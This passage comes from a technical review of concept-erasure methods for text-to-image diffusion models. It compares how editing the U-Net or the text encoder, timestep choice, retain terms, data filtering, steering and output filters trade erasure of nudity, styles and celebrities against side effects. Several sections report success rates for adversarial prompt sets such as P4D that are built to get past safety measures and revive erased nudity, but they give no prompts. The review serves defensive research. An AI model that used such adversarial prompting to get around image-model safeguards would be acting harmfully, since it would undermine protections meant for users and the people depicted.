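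The advantage didn't carry over to art styles. After erasing 100 styles, ANT had a CLIP score of 26.8 on retained styles, compared with 28.6 for MACE and 28.9 for the original model. On COCO captions, ANT scored 27.6 and MACE 29.5. ANT removed the target styles more thoroughly than MACE but preserved other content less well.

Later tests by the KSCU researchers were much less favourable to ANT. For nudity, Li and colleagues had reported an FID of 14.4 for ANT, close to the original model's 14.0, but the retest gave 25.4. After erasing 50 celebrities, accuracy on other celebrities was only 0.2% with ANT, compared with 0.4% with ESD and 26.4% with KSCU. The KSCU researchers may have trained ANT without MACE's separate adapters, which could explain why its celebrity result was so much worse.

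KSCU's extra loss normally pushes the empty-prompt estimate slightly away from nudity. Holding this estimate at its original value instead improved FID from 14.1 to 13.5 but reduced nudity removal from 96.5% to 93.6%. A much stronger push worsened FID to 23.0 and removed only slightly more nudity. These methods therefore change more than which steps are trained, and protecting the empty prompt may matter as much as the choice of steps.

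### When the model decides on a concept

Training only on selected steps requires knowing when the target concept forms during generation. Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *SPARE*, tested this by changing the prompt partway through. When they changed "green apple" to "red apple" after five steps, the apple stayed green. When they changed "fox" to "dog" halfway through a 30-step run, the model could still produce a dog. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) uses this kind of test to measure how late the prompt can be changed and still insert a concept with a probability of 50% or 70%.

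The frequency argument probably explains the two examples. The overall colour of an apple is a coarse pattern, so early steps determine it. A fox and a dog can share a pose and an outline and differ mainly in finer features, so later steps can still determine which animal appears.

Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Steps Matter*, used a different measure on 36 concepts. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 30 steps with pairs of prompts such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a nude woman". At each step, they measured how much the added concept changed the output of cross-attention. They called this the concept's energy and compared three groups of 12 concepts:

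- For content concepts, such as nudity, blood and weapons, half of the total energy had occurred by step 4.2 on average, and 90% by step 13.6.
- For objects, such as churches and dogs, the figures were 6.3 and 18.1.
- For styles, such as Picasso's and watercolour, they were 8.7 and 22.4.

The order was the same in SDXL. This seems to conflict with the results of the prompt switches. Most of the energy for objects comes before the halfway point, yet switching the prompt at that point can still turn a fox into a dog. Colour is also a large part of many styles, but styles fade last, while the apple's colour settles almost at once.

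The energy measure shows when the prompt influences the image most, while a prompt switch shows when it is too late to make the image match a new prompt. Even if the original prompt has a strong influence early on, a new prompt may still change the image later. For example, the model may respond little to the word "fox" once the latent already looks like a fox, but strongly if the word is changed to "dog".

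The comparisons also differ. Bandara and colleagues added a concept to a prompt, which can require a new layout. Mola and colleagues replaced one concept with another, called the anchor, so the relevant timesteps depend on both. When they replaced Angelina Jolie with Jennifer Lopez, their procedure selected timesteps from 100 to 600, where 1,000 is pure noise. When they replaced her with Vin Diesel, it selected 300 to 900.

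The energy measure may also make localised concepts seem to fade sooner than they do, because it averages the changes in cross-attention over the whole image before measuring their size. Mola and colleagues found that the word "truck" acts on fewer and fewer positions as generation proceeds. If an object's influence shrinks to a small area, its measured energy falls even if its effect there stays strong. A style covers the whole image, so averaging would reduce its measured energy less.

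Training experiments don't support using one fixed range of timesteps for all styles either. Mola and colleagues trained models for 50 updates to replace one style with another, using either the 600 noisiest of the 1,000 timesteps or the 600 least noisy. When they replaced Picasso's style with a cartoon style, Picasso's style remained in 52% of the images after training on the noisiest timesteps and in none after training on the least noisy. When they replaced the cartoon style with one called Cold Warm, the cartoon style remained in 66% of the images after training on the noisiest timesteps and in all of them after training on the least noisy.

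Averaged over seven replacements, the target remained in 55% of images after training on early denoising steps, 45% after training on late steps and 37% after training on all steps. With ranges that the researchers chose using prompt switches, it remained in 31%. The individual results are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 images per test, so small differences could be due to chance. The experiment measured only how quickly training removed the target, so it doesn't show whether a better range causes fewer side effects.

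*Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* chooses which steps to train using broader categories of concept. Its method, KSCU, trains on the last 70% of denoising steps for nudity and objects, the last 50% for styles and the last 20% for individual people or landmarks. Styles have already passed more than half of their energy by the halfway point, but KSCU still completely removed all ten styles in its main test. It kept 88.7% accuracy on other styles, compared with 85.7% for ESD.

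Training on late denoising steps can probably remove a style even after most of the prompt's influence has passed, because it pushes the image away from the style instead of just removing the word's effect. Guidance then makes that push much stronger. Training on late steps may also affect the early steps, since they share weights. Successfully erasing a concept this way therefore doesn't prove that the concept is determined late in denoising.

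### The cheapest steps to intervene in

Bandara and colleagues also tested different steps without shared weights complicating the comparison. They suppressed the parts of cross-attention associated with nudity during selected generation steps and left the model unchanged during the others. They measured success on P4D, a set of prompts designed to get past safety measures, and CLIP score on 1,000 COCO captions.

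| Steps with suppression | P4D prompts that produced nudity | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 31.54 |
| 0–5 | 37.9% | 31.47 |
| 5–10 | 57.6% | 31.41 |
| 10–20 | 63.2% | 31.24 |
| 20–30 | 67.4% | 31.12 |
| All | 18.5% | 30.64 |

Intervening at the earliest steps erased the most and lowered the CLIP score the least, which seems to contradict the advice to fine-tune on late steps. But this intervention affects only the chosen steps, while fine-tuning on early steps can also damage late ones. The intervention also weakens the prompt's influence, whereas ESD trains the model to steer away from the concept.

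The CLIP score may make early interventions look safer than they are. An early change can lead to a different picture that still matches the caption, whereas a late change may show up as a flaw because few steps remain to form a coherent new picture. This fits the theory that early changes can send a trajectory to a different cluster of images, while later steps repair the details. Early intervention could therefore alter images more but damage them less visibly, and this experiment can't measure how much they were altered.

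Bandara and colleagues used the energy profile to design a method that suppresses a concept most strongly when its energy is high. It reduced the share of successful P4D prompts to 10.9%, with a CLIP score of 31.37. A constant version with about the same total suppression reduced the share only to 43.3%, with a CLIP score of 31.16. At least in this setting, the timing of suppression matters as well as the total amount.

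### Losses on the finished image

ESD computes its loss on one random denoising step at a time, so the loss doesn't measure the combined effect of its changes on the image. *EraseFlow* (2025) instead learns from complete denoising trajectories. *Obliviate* applies the same idea to autoregressive models by training on whole generated sequences rather than single predictions.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, train on the finished image alone. (This is not the group behind Forget-Me-Not.) Let $F(x_T,c)$ be the image that a model makes from noise $x_T$ and prompt $c$ over the entire sampling run. For a target $c$ and a retained concept $r$, their loss is

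$$L = \lVert F_{\text{edit}}(x_T,c)-F_{\text{orig}}(x_T,\text{empty prompt})\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert F_{\text{edit}}(x_T,r)-F_{\text{orig}}(x_T,r)\rVert^2$$

The first part of the loss replaces the target with what the original model generates without a prompt. The second part is a retain term weighted by $\beta$. The gradient is backpropagated through all the sampling steps. Storing every intermediate result would take too much memory, so the program stores only the latent after each step and recomputes the rest when needed.

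The two kinds of retain term can give very different losses for the same changes. In the earlier 50-step run with an amplification factor of 1, each step added 0.01 in the same direction, for a final shift of 0.5. The squared changes at the individual steps add up to 0.005, while the squared change in the finished image is 0.25, 50 times as large. If half of the changes pointed the other way, the sum over steps would still be 0.005, but the loss on the finished image would be zero. The finished-image loss thus penalises changes that accumulate but not changes that cancel. Like an LPIPS distance, it doesn't distinguish damage from harmless alteration.

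Zhang and colleagues mainly tested their method on FLUX.1-schnell, a 12-billion-parameter transformer that generates images in few steps. After they erased fictional characters such as Superman and Batman, a vision-language model detected the erased character in 10% of images, compared with 81% for ESD and 11% for concept ablation. FID was 44.4 for their method, 46.9 for ESD, 96.5 for concept ablation and 40.4 for the original model. Structural similarity to the original model's images was 0.51 for their method, 0.32 for ESD and 0.38 for concept ablation. After they erased nudity, their method had an FID of 41.3, compared with 43.2 for ESD, but ESD had the better CLIP score, 0.31 against 0.29.

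These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss, because the method also learns which neurons to switch off in the feed-forward and normalisation layers instead of adjusting weights. The choice of layers had a large effect. With the same loss, switching off neurons only in the feed-forward layers left nudity in 58% of images, compared with 4% when the method used both kinds of layer, and gave an FID of 65.3. The ablations vary the layers, the prompts, the length of training and $\beta$, but none trains the same neuron mask with a per-step loss.

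Zhang and colleagues also argue from theory that per-step losses give noisier training signals because they add up estimates from many steps. But the noise depends on how those estimates vary together as well as how many there are, and a gradient that passes back through the whole run can grow or shrink at every step. A long run on a U-Net would test this argument harder than FLUX.1-schnell's few steps. Zhang and colleagues give example pictures but no scores for SDXL, which does have a U-Net.

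## Comparisons of editing the U-Net with editing the text encoder

An edited U-Net processes every prompt, whichever layers, steps or loss researchers choose for the edit. They can instead freeze the U-Net and edit the text encoder. A few studies have tried both, and one used the same loss for each.

### The argument for a frozen U-Net

Fuchi and Takagi (2024) argue in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* that the U-Net generates the image and the text encoder only guides its content, so a model with an unchanged U-Net should still make good images. Images may match their prompts less closely, but for the target concept that is the aim. They also warn that fine-tuning the U-Net can lower the quality of images generated without a prompt.

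With the U-Net frozen, the noise estimate for a prompt $p$ can change only through its text vectors $\tau(p)$. For a given latent, the change is about

$$\Delta e \approx K(z_t,t)\,\Delta\tau(p)$$

where $K$ is the derivative of the U-Net's output with respect to the text vectors. If an edit leaves the vectors of a prompt and of the empty prompt exactly as they were, every step stays the same and the model makes the same picture from the same seed. Null-space projection aims for a similar guarantee inside the U-Net, but only for the prompts it protects.

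The argument has gaps, though, because editing the text encoder can also have side effects. The encoder uses one set of weights for all prompts, so training it on "nudity" can move the vectors for "beach". It also processes the empty prompt and the start token, which influence every image. And the U-Net was trained on the original encoder's vectors, so it may generate poor images from vectors unlike those, even though its own weights haven't changed.

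### Erasing the Eiffel Tower

Fuchi and Takagi's method raises the normal diffusion training loss on four real photographs of the target. It updates the text encoder's feed-forward networks and its last self-attention layer. Training takes eight updates for a proper noun such as "Eiffel Tower" and ten for a common noun such as "banana". It finishes in seven or eight seconds, compared with about an hour for ESD-x.

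The method has no anchor. Fuchi and Takagi expected a small change in the encoder to move a concept to one nearby, and their pictures fit this: the Eiffel Tower became another tower, and Snoopy became a dog. They tested neighbouring concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the CLIP score:

| Method | Edited part | Eiffel Tower (erased) | Tokyo Tower | Triumphal arch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.256 | 0.283 | 0.286 |
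| ESD-x | U-Net | 0.111 | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| UCE | U-Net | 0.213 | 0.241 | 0.284 |
| SPM | U-Net adapters | 0.190 | 0.277 | 0.283 |
| Fuchi and Takagi | Text encoder | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.281 |

The encoder edit preserved Tokyo Tower much better than ESD-x did. But SPM, another U-Net method, preserved it even better and lowered the Eiffel Tower score further. So this table gives no reason to prefer editing the text encoder in general.

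The CLIP score is also weak evidence about erasure, and Fuchi and Takagi doubt that it is suitable for judging erasure at all. They point out that ESD-x has the lowest score for the Eiffel Tower partly because its pictures are unrelated to the prompt, while a picture of some other tower still matches the prompt fairly well. They did not measure FID, so they assumed without testing that image quality would survive. Their method also failed to remove churches and parachutes. They suspect this is because such broad concepts occupy a large region of the encoder's vector space.

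### The same loss on both networks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, come closest to a controlled comparison. (They are a different group from the Zhang groups behind Forget-Me-Not and the finished-image loss.) They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by training either the U-Net or the text encoder, and computed FID on 10,000 COCO captions. The original model's FID was 16.70.

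| Training | FID, U-Net edited | FID, text encoder edited |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 18.18 | 59.10 |
| ESD with adversarial training | 26.48 | not reported |
| AdvUnlearn (the same, plus a retain term) | 19.88 | 19.34 |

With plain ESD, freezing the U-Net did not preserve image quality. Training the text encoder raised FID by 42 points, compared with 1.5 points for training the U-Net.

However, these two edits differ greatly in strength. Deliberate attempts to bring nudity back succeeded 73% of the time after the U-Net edit and 4% of the time after the encoder edit. A weaker encoder edit might have done much less damage, but there are no results for ESD with the two edits at equal strength.

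One possible reason for the collapse is that ESD's loss depends on the text vectors only through the noise estimate they produce for the target. Any vectors that give the right estimate satisfy the loss, however unusual they are, and nothing in the loss prevents the vectors of other prompts from changing too.

### How the retain term works

AdvUnlearn adds two things to ESD. It trains on prompts that revive the target, and it penalises changes on retained prompts:

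$$L = L_{\text{ESD}} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_r\left[\lVert e_{\text{edit}}(z_t,r,t) - e_{\text{orig}}(z_t,r,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

The retained prompts $r$ come from a list of 243, all of the form "a photo of" followed by an object class. A language model first removes any prompts that might produce the target concept. Each update uses five prompts from the list, and $\gamma$ is 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects.

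At the start of training the edited and original models agree, so the retain term and its gradient are both zero. It begins to act only when the edit moves a retained output. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, the earlier linear formula turns it into

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_r\left[\lVert J(x_r)\,\Delta\theta\rVert^2\right]$$

This penalizes a weight change only if it alters the retained outputs, however large the change is. The retain term is therefore a soft version of null-space projection, because it penalizes changes in harmful directions but still allows them. The same formula applies to both networks. When the text encoder is trained, $J$ includes the path from the encoder's weights through the frozen U-Net.

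The U-Net results isolate the effect of the retain term, because they include adversarial training with and without it. Adding it lowered FID from 26.48 to 19.88. The encoder's drop from 59.10 to 19.34 can't be credited to the retain term alone, since AdvUnlearn also adds adversarial training. But adversarial training made FID worse on the U-Net, so the retain term probably accounts for most of the encoder's improvement too.

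FID was about the same, at 19.10, when Zhang and colleagues based the retained prompts on ImageNet classes instead of COCO's object classes. The protection evidently extends beyond the listed classes, which eases the concern that COCO-based prompts protect COCO captions in particular and make the result look better than it should. However, nudity was easier to bring back with the ImageNet prompts.

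The protection makes images match ordinary captions less well. When Zhang and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 for the encoder, the CLIP score on these captions improved from 0.282 to 0.300, but attempts to revive nudity succeeded 37% of the time instead of 13%.

AdvUnlearn erased nudity much more thoroughly when it edited the text encoder than when it edited the U-Net, at nearly equal FID. Attempts to revive nudity succeeded 21% of the time after the encoder edit and 65% after the U-Net edit, which is the study's best evidence for choosing the encoder. But the encoder version's CLIP score was only 0.290, compared with 0.302 for ESD on the U-Net and 0.311 for the original model. This would be expected if the U-Net still produces good images but the edited encoder represents the prompt less accurately. The study gives no CLIP score for AdvUnlearn on the U-Net, so it isn't clear how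 much of the loss comes from the choice of network. In the SEE benchmark, AdvUnlearn preserved the concepts meant to be kept no better than most U-Net methods did.

### Does the loss matter more than the network?

Methods that edit the U-Net differ from each other far more than the two versions of AdvUnlearn do. Zhang and colleagues report these FIDs:

| Method | Edited part | Nudity erased | "Church" erased |
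|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | U-Net | 16.86 | 16.49 |
| SPM | U-Net adapters | 17.48 | 16.76 |
| ESD | U-Net | 18.18 | 20.95 |
| SalUn | U-Net | 33.62 | 17.38 |
| ScissorHands | U-Net | 128.53 | 68.02 |
| EraseDiff | U-Net | 233.31 | 17.46 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 19.34 | 18.06 |

For nudity, FID varies by more than 200 points across U-Net methods, while moving ESD from the U-Net to the text encoder added 41. The training recipe therefore seems to matter more than which network is edited. The variation may not be due to the loss alone, because the methods also differ in learning rate, number of updates and training data. Some of the lowest FIDs come from methods that erased little.

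A single bad result for a U-Net method is poor evidence against editing U-Nets, because results can vary widely even for one method. EraseDiff had an FID of 233 after erasing nudity and 17 after erasing churches, though it edited the U-Net both times. Even for the same target, nudity, Zhang and colleagues measured a CLIP score of 0.180 for EraseDiff, while Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, measured 0.307, close to their original model's 0.315. The two groups presumably tested differently trained versions.

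The effect of choosing to edit the U-Net or the text encoder depends on the loss. The choice made a large difference to FID with plain ESD and almost none with AdvUnlearn.

### Losses designed for the text encoder

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 disagree on which network is safer to edit, but they show that encoder edits improve greatly when the loss is defined directly on the text vectors.

Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, argue that ESD's loss suits the U-Net but not the text encoder. They compute their own loss without running the U-Net. This loss keeps the vectors of 30,000 safe prompts close to their original values and turns those of 30,000 unsafe prompts perpendicular to their original directions.

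They chose to rotate the vectors after a separate test. Rotating the vectors of unsafe prompts by a set distance removed 99% of the nudity, while lengthening them by the same distance removed only 36%. For safe prompts, both changes altered the images considerably, so the safe part of the loss penalises any change in direction or length.

On 1,000 COCO captions, the average LPIPS distance from the original model's images was 0.50 for ESD, which edits the U-Net. It was 0.51 for AdvUnlearn and 0.22 for SafeText, which both edit the text encoder. The two encoder edits differed from each other far more than AdvUnlearn differed from ESD. The order was the same on two other sets of safe prompts. LPIPS measures how much images change, not whether they get worse. SafeText also had many more retained prompts than AdvUnlearn, which had 243, so the type of loss may explain only part of SafeText's advantage.

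Lee and colleagues (not the group that measured parameter drift) use no retained prompts. Their method, HiRM, trains only the text encoder's first block, which causal tracing had linked to visual concepts, but applies the loss to the last block's output. One version, HiRM-S, trains the target's final vectors to match those of a replacement, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". The location of the loss mattered. When they trained the first block to give random outputs for nudity, the CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 0.310 to 0.187. HiRM-R, which instead uses random vectors at the last block, scored 0.304 in a larger test in which the original model scored 0.315.

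They compared HiRM with other methods on UnlearnCanvas, the benchmark of painted styles and objects. The table gives the share of images without the target and the accuracy on retained concepts of the same kind:

| Method | Edited part | Style removed | Other styles kept | Object removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | U-Net | 98.6% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| UCE | U-Net | 98.4% | 60.2% | 94.3% | 39.4% |
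| SalUn | U-Net | 86.3% | 90.4% | 86.9% | 96.4% |
| RECE | U-Net | 78.4% | 97.6% | 84.2% | 98.4% |
| Diff-QuickFix | Text encoder | 96.4% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 98.4% |
| HiRM-S | Text encoder | 96.2% | 92.7% | 96.2% | 97.8% |

This is the clearest result in favour of editing the encoder. Both encoder methods removed at least 94% of the targets and kept more than 92% of their neighbours. No U-Net method did both. (Diff-QuickFix is the one-layer edit by Basu and colleagues.) But every test prompt has the same short form, with one object and one style, so the benchmark doesn't test longer descriptions.

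The advantage disappeared for nudity. On COCO captions, ESD and concept ablation, which edit the U-Net, had CLIP scores of 0.313 and 0.316, compared with 0.306 for HiRM-S and 0.289 for Diff-QuickFix. ESD left more nudity in its images than HiRM-S, but concept ablation left nearly as little, with nudity in 1.1% of images from the I2P prompts compared with 0.7% for HiRM-S. Lee and colleagues suggest that nudity is harder for Diff-QuickFix because it is more abstract than a style or an object and often emerges from posture and context.

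The newest comparison, by Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, puts the best methods of each type almost level. TEA trains a second network, a discriminator, to tell the vectors of unsafe prompts from those of matching safe prompts, and trains the encoder to make them indistinguishable. A retain term keeps the safe prompts' vectors pointing in their original directions. Results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 were as follows, with the first column of figures averaged over three sets of prompts designed to get past safety measures:

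| Method | Edited part | Prompts that still produced nudity | FID on COCO | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 93% | – | 31.45 |
| SPM | U-Net adapters | 83% | 5.5 | 31.36 |
| ESD | U-Net | 33% | 12.0 | 30.55 |
| SalUn | U-Net | 4% | 36.4 | 28.80 |
| GLoCE | Modules added to the U-Net | 3% | 14.0 | 30.16 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 1% | 14.4 | 29.17 |
| TEA | Text encoder | 1% | 14.0 | 30.72 |

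The last four methods erased nudity about equally well, which makes their side effects easier to compare. GLoCE works in the U-Net and TEA works in the text encoder, but they have the same FID. SalUn also works in the U-Net, yet its FID differs from GLoCE's by 22 points. TEA has a slightly higher CLIP score than GLoCE, but AdvUnlearn scores lower than both.

GLoCE protected neighbouring concepts better than TEA did. It attaches a small module to the U-Net for each target, with a gate that activates the module only when the image features resemble that target. After Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities, a classifier recognised 100 other celebrities in 82.6% of TEA's images, compared with 89.8% for the original model. GLoCE's rate was close to the original model's, but the erased celebrities were still recognisable in 5.2% of its images of them, against less than 1% with TEA. When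 the target was Van Gogh, GLoCE hardly altered pictures in other artists' styles, but it also altered pictures in Van Gogh's style much less than TEA did.

Text vectors may also lack some of the information needed to single out a concept. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that builds its edit from activations recorded while the U-Net generates images. Building the edit from text vectors instead raised the target's share in the results from 0.14 to 0.39, while retention within the same category stayed at about 0.61. Both versions edited the same network, so the test doesn't rule out a successful edit of the text encoder.

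### Moving an edited encoder to another model

An edited text encoder has one practical advantage: developers can reuse it. Many models share the same CLIP encoder, as *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) notes, so one edit could serve them all. Zhang and colleagues took the encoder they had trained with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and put it into three other models without further training:

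| Model | FID, own and edited encoder | CLIP score, own and edited encoder | Successful attempts to revive nudity, own and edited encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 16.70, 19.34 | 0.311, 0.290 | 100%, 21% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16.86, 19.27 | 0.311, 0.289 | 96%, 16% |
| DreamShaper | 23.01, 27.40 | 0.312, 0.295 | 90%, 61% |
| Protogen | 20.63, 24.47 | 0.314, 0.298 | 83%, 43% |

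The edited text encoder also caused side effects when it was reused in other models. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is nearly the same model as Stable Diffusion 1.4, both the erasure and the damage were about as large as in 1.4. In DreamShaper and Protogen, the erasure was much weaker and FID rose more than in 1.4, though the CLIP score fell slightly less. Reusing an encoder therefore saves training but can give a worse trade-off between erasure and side effects, probably because each U-Net responds differently to the same text vectors.

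FLUX reads the prompt through two encoders, CLIP and T5. When Lee and colleagues replaced only its CLIP encoder with one edited by HiRM-R, the CLIP score on COCO captions stayed at 0.308, but the share of I2P images with nudity fell only from 4.5% to 3.2%. The unedited T5 encoder could still supply the concept. Concept ablation, trained on FLUX itself, reduced the share to 1.8%, with a CLIP score of 0.302. Farashah and colleagues edited the encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which also uses T5, and found that the edited encoders made nudity rarer in FLUX too. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the edit lowered the CLIP score from 32.3 to 31.1.

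Developers can also combine an edited text encoder with an edited U-Net. Lee and colleagues used SPEED to erase 50 celebrities from the U-Net and HiRM-S to erase nudity from the encoder. Accuracy on retained celebrities fell from 88.5% with SPEED alone to 79.3% with both edits, even though the encoder edit did not target celebrities.

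## Comparisons with other ways of removing knowledge from generative models

Editing the text encoder still changes weights that every prompt uses. Developers can instead train a new model without the concept, or intervene during generation without changing the weights. These alternatives also have side effects, and comparing them with those of fine-tuning a U-Net helps show how much of the damage comes from the fine-tuning.

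### Training a new model on filtered data

The most direct way to keep a concept out of a model is to remove it from the training data. Developers run a detector over the dataset, discard the images it flags and train from scratch. Because they don't edit trained weights, there is no erasure loss to cause parameter drift or affect other concepts.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the best-known example of filtering the training data. Its developers used a detector to filter sexual content out of LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images. *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on the I2P prompts and found that its pictures contained fewer exposed body parts than those of version 1.4, but the reduction was less than 30%. The paper's own erasure method, SPM, achieved a reduction of 85% on version 1.4 without retraining the model.

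The small drop probably understates the effect of filtering. Of the roughly 1,500 body parts counted in version 1.4's images, more than half were feet, armpits and bellies, which are not the main target of a filter for sexual content. The same breakdown suggests that SPM removed much more than nudity. Even if it removed every breast, buttock and genital, it must also have removed about three quarters of the feet, armpits and bellies to cut the total by 85%. Many of these probably belonged to nude figures, but the total doesn't distinguish them from a clothed person's bare feet.

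Filtering also affects retained concepts. Lyu and colleagues point out that the new model picks up the detector's biases. If a detector wrongly flags many beach photographs, for example, the model has fewer of them to learn from. Retraining also changes practically every picture that a given seed produces, even if the pictures are just as good. Stable Diffusion 2.0 also uses a different text encoder from version 1.4, so comparing the two models' abilities can't isolate the effect of the filter.

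The main obstacle to retraining is that every new removal request requires another full training run. *All but One* (Hong, Lee and Woo) calls this infeasible for individual requests, and Zhang and colleagues, who developed the finished-image loss, call it impractical for the same reason. By contrast, ESD needs about 0.7 GPU-hours per concept, according to Lyu and colleagues' measurement.

### Steering during generation

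Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) keeps the weights and changes the guidance. At each step it computes a third noise estimate, using a prompt that describes the unwanted content, and subtracts that direction. In simplified form,

$$e = e_{\text{uncond}} + w\left[(e_{\text{cond}} - e_{\text{uncond}}) - m\,(e_{\text{unsafe}} - e_{\text{uncond}})\right]$$

SLD calculates the strength $m$ separately for each number in the latent, and a threshold sets it to zero where no correction seems necessary. If $m$ is zero everywhere, the picture is the same as the original model's. The third estimate adds little time. Lyu and colleagues measured 3.3 seconds per image instead of 3.

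Freezing the weights doesn't protect neighbouring concepts, however. To avoid horses, SLD subtracts the direction that leads to a horse, and much of that direction probably leads to a donkey too. SAFREE, a 2025 successor, instead removes the part of the prompt's text vectors that lies in the target's subspace. SEOT also changes the text vectors during generation.

Wang and colleagues tested all three alongside methods that train weights. The table pairs methods that removed the target about equally often. The original model scores 100 in the last two columns.

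| Method | What it changes | Target removed | Neighbours | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEOT | Text vectors | 82.6% | 85 | 99 |
| ESD | U-Net weights | 80.7% | 81 | 97 |
| SAFREE | Text vectors | 91.4% | 65 | 86 |
| TRUST | Selected U-Net neurons | 94.2% | 76 | 98 |
| SLD | Noise estimate | 99.6% | 59 | 89 |
| CPE | Trained attention gates | 99.6% | 72 | 100 |

SEOT did slightly better than ESD, but in the other two pairs the trained method preserved more, even for unrelated concepts. Scores for neighbours had standard deviations of 9 to 18 points across the five targets, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. Still, these results are no evidence that leaving the U-Net's weights unchanged is enough to prevent side effects.

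SLD may also be much less effective on newer models. Zhang and colleagues found that 85% of the images FLUX generated with SLD still contained the erased fictional characters. SLD reduced nudity only from 64% to 39%, while ESD reduced it to 22%.

*RASteer* (2026) steers the network's internal activations and accounts for overlap between concepts. It first removes the parts of the steering direction shared with retained concepts, and it steers less strongly when the overlap is large. In its examples on Stable Diffusion 2.1, it erased Snoopy and preserved Mickey Mouse's face better than CASteer, an earlier steering method. Some pictures still contained face-like remnants and odd textures after erasure. *RASteer* also has the same dilemma as null-space projection, because little of the steering direction remains when the concepts overlap heavily.

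### A limit for every method?

Wang and colleagues argue that no method can avoid this trade-off. Let $\kappa$ be the share of the target's region of activations that other concepts also occupy, and let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. Their theorem puts a lower limit on $\gamma$, the average distance by which erasure moves the activations of other concepts:

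$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the probability of drawing a concept can change with the activations. The theorem holds regardless of how the edit works, so it covers steering as well as fine-tuning.

The measurements fit the predicted proportion well. The overlap and the limit are both 3.3 times as high for dog as for castle. When STEREO erased the two concepts, the activations of dog's neighbours moved by 257 on average and those of castle's neighbours by 76, a ratio of 3.4.

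The proof is less convincing than this match. It treats a share of the target's region as the same share of all other prompts, but most prompts have nothing to do with dogs. The theorem also averages over every other concept, while the measurements cover only neighbouring concepts. The result supports an exact limit less strongly than it supports the claim that overlap makes erasure harder.

### Output filters

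A filter checks each picture after the model generates it. Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd come with a safety checker for sexual content, and OpenAI trained several separate detectors for DALL·E 3. A filter disturbs the generator least of all the methods, because every picture that passes is identical to the original. Fine-tuning rarely comes close to that. Hong and colleagues designed their method to change as little as possible, yet after it erased nudity, structural similarity to the original model's pictures was 0.76, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.23 for ESD.

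A filter's side effect is blocking harmless images. Hong and colleagues report that the Stable Diffusion checker has a high false positive rate and blocks images almost unpredictably, which is a particular problem for applications that need a continuous stream of images. Even a fairly accurate filter can block more safe images than unsafe ones. If 1% of 10,000 images are unsafe and the filter wrongly blocks 2% of the rest, it blocks 198 safe images and at most 100 unsafe ones.

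*GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers cannot enforce filters or steering once people download a model. This is the main argument for accepting the side effects of changing the weights.

### SPM and its prompt-dependent adapters

Lyu and colleagues designed SPM to combine some advantages of training and filtering. They blame the side effects of fine-tuning on parameter drift. They say drift first alters pictures of all kinds, sometimes distorting them. As the changes grow, especially with several targets, the model begins to lose other concepts, an effect they call erosion. They also criticise retain terms that train on generated pictures, because a few thousand handwritten prompts cover only a small and possibly biased part of what the model can generate.

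SPM freezes the U-Net and attaches a tiny adapter to its layers. If a layer normally computes $Wx$, it now computes

$$y = Wx + g\,(a^T x)\,b$$

The vector $a$ detects a pattern in the layer's input, and $b$ is the correction the adapter adds when that pattern is present. Training determines both. The gate $g$ depends on the prompt and applies only during generation.

With $g$ fixed at 1, this is the same as adding the matrix $b\,a^T$ to $W$, which is the type of edit in the earlier cross-attention example. Freezing $W$ alone therefore doesn't prevent spillover.

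Two other features limit the spillover. One is a retain term that picks concepts at random, with probability proportional to

$$(1-|\cos\varphi|)^{\alpha}$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the concept's text vector and the target's. At $\alpha = 1$, training picks a concept with a cosine of 0.1 4.5 times as often as one with a cosine of 0.8. Lyu and colleagues want the erasure to cover synonyms, so they protect distant concepts most, but this also gives genuine neighbours the least protection.

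The other feature is the gate, which equals the similarity between the prompt and the target's name or the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt, whichever is larger. A long description of a night sky in the style of Van Gogh has a similarity of only 0.46 to "Van Gogh", but it contains the whole name, so the gate opens fully. For an unrelated prompt, the gate stays nearly closed.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used CLIP to check how often the pictures looked more like the replacement than like Snoopy, and calculated FID between the edited and original models' pictures of other concepts:

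| Method | Looked more like the replacement | FID, Mickey | FID, Pikachu | FID, dog | FID, legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 78% | 129 | 72 | 46 | 55 |
| Concept ablation | 6% | 111 | 71 | 96 | 56 |
| SPM | 20% | 28 | 19 | 10 | 7 |

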